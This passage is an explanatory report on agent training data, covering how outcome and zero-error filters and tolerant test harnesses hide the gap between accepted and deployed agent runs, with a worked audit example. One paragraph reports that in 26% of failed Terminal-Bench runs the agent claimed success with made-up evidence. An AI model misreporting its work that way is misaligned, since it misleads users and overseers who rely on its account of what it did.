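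The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, had become unrecoverable by about step 12, and had shown a visible sign by about step 16. Many runs had much less time to recover than these figures suggest, because the median gap between making the decisive error and becoming unrecoverable was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent didn't recover, so a better agent might have had longer.

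In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without a message, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. It discovered the mistake 21 steps later, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Unchecked assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the failures, more than any other cause. Training on recoveries from error messages would help little here, because the message came long after the mistake.

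Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. An outcome filter would keep 610 of the 1,794 runs, or 34%. A zero-error rule that caught every mistake the annotators found would keep only about 177 runs, or 10%, and none of them would show a recovery.

Successful runs responded to at least one error signal 92% of the time, compared with 37% for failed runs, although both received such signals about equally often. Acting on errors is clearly part of success, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because Zhao and colleagues count only responses made before a run became unrecoverable, which gives failed runs less time to respond.

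In 26% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. The benchmark's tests catch these failures, but real sessions often have no final test, so deployed agents could perform worse than they did in these runs without anyone noticing. A developer who filtered deployed sessions by the agent's closing message would keep similar sessions as training data.

### How a harness can hide the gap

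Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web. During RL, a run ended at the first malformed call or wrong tool name. The trained agent earned an average reward of 0.6986 when tested under the same rule.

They then changed only the test harness. The new harness tried to repair malformed JSON automatically. If that failed or the error was of another kind, it sent the agent a message describing the error and let it continue. The average reward rose to 0.7107, a small gain equal to about 14 of the 1,176 test questions. Some of that gain may come from the automatic repair, so it doesn't show how well the agent reads error messages. Using the tolerant harness during training as well made no meaningful difference.

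The strict harness turned every such error into a failed run, while the tolerant one made some of them harmless. Both scores are valid, but a developer who tests an agent in a tolerant harness and deploys it in a strict one will see more failures than the tests showed. A benchmark can also hide faults if its developers drop broken runs. *Natural Language Tools* repeated any request that hit an error or timeout until it got a clean response. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly due to infrastructure problems. Both choices make sense for studying models, but users still experience such failures.

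### An audit of generated, accepted and deployed runs

A developer can measure the filter's part in the gap by comparing three sets of runs: everything the teacher generated, the runs that the rule accepted, and a sample from real use. For any average, the gap between accepted and deployed runs is the sum of two differences:

$$\text{deployed} - \text{accepted} = (\text{generated} - \text{accepted}) + (\text{deployed} - \text{generated}).$$

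Filtering accounts for the difference between generated and accepted runs, and everything else accounts for the difference between deployed and generated ones.

Suppose a developer generates 600 runs on short tasks and 400 on long ones. The rule requires a successful outcome and allows at most one error, and it accepts 420 of the short runs and 80 of the long ones. After training and deployment, the developer samples real sessions and has people judge their outcomes:

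| Measure | Generated | Accepted | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs on long tasks | 40% | 16% | 50% |
| Short-task runs that pass the rule | 70% | 100% | 55% |
| Long-task runs that pass the rule | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Average number of turns | 22 | 13 | 31 |
| Errors per 100 turns | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Turns with an error earlier in the run | 50% | 15% | 65% |
| Different tools used | 14 | 9 | 16 |

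Deployed runs average 18 more turns than accepted ones. Filtering accounts for 9 of those turns, and longer real sessions account for the rest. If accepted runs average 9 turns on short tasks and 34 on long ones, reweighting them to match the original mix of tasks raises their overall average from 13 to 19, which recovers 6 of the 9 turns lost to filtering. The developer would need to generate longer tasks to close the rest of the gap.

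Filtering causes 6 points of the gap of 10 errors per 100 turns. It also causes 35 points of the 50-point gap in the share of turns that follow an error. That share is the best single measure of how much the student practices working after a mistake. Reweighting tasks would hardly help, because no accepted run has more than one error. The developer could instead keep successful runs with more errors and mask the faulty turns.

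Developers need to compare tools by name, because total counts can hide a mismatch. Suppose deployment uses 16 tools, of which 12 appear in the generated runs but only 8 in the accepted ones. A looser filter could restore examples of the four tools that were filtered out, but the developer would have to generate new runs for the four that never appeared.

The developer has to count errors in the model's raw output, before any harness or server repairs it. Otherwise, the agent will seem more careful in a deployment with automatic repair. The developer should also count malformed calls, failed tools and server faults separately, and check how often the agent fails to call a tool at all. People still need to read a sample of runs to find wrong results that raise no error.

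The student produces the deployed runs and the teacher produces the generated ones, so the difference between them includes the student's lower skill as well as the new conditions. The developer can separate the two effects by running the student on the original tasks in the original harness. Suppose the generated runs have 8 errors per 100 turns and the deployed runs have 12. If the student makes 11 in the original setup, the new conditions explain only 1 of the 4 extra errors, and the student would need better training even if the conditions had not changed.

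The same approach works before deployment if the developer has some real requests. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 of the target tasks were enough to rank tool schemas by difficulty for a given model nearly as well as the full set of 2,748, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Simple test calls written from the tool descriptions did worse, with correlations of 0.57 or below, because a model can follow a schema in a single call and still fail with it over a whole task.
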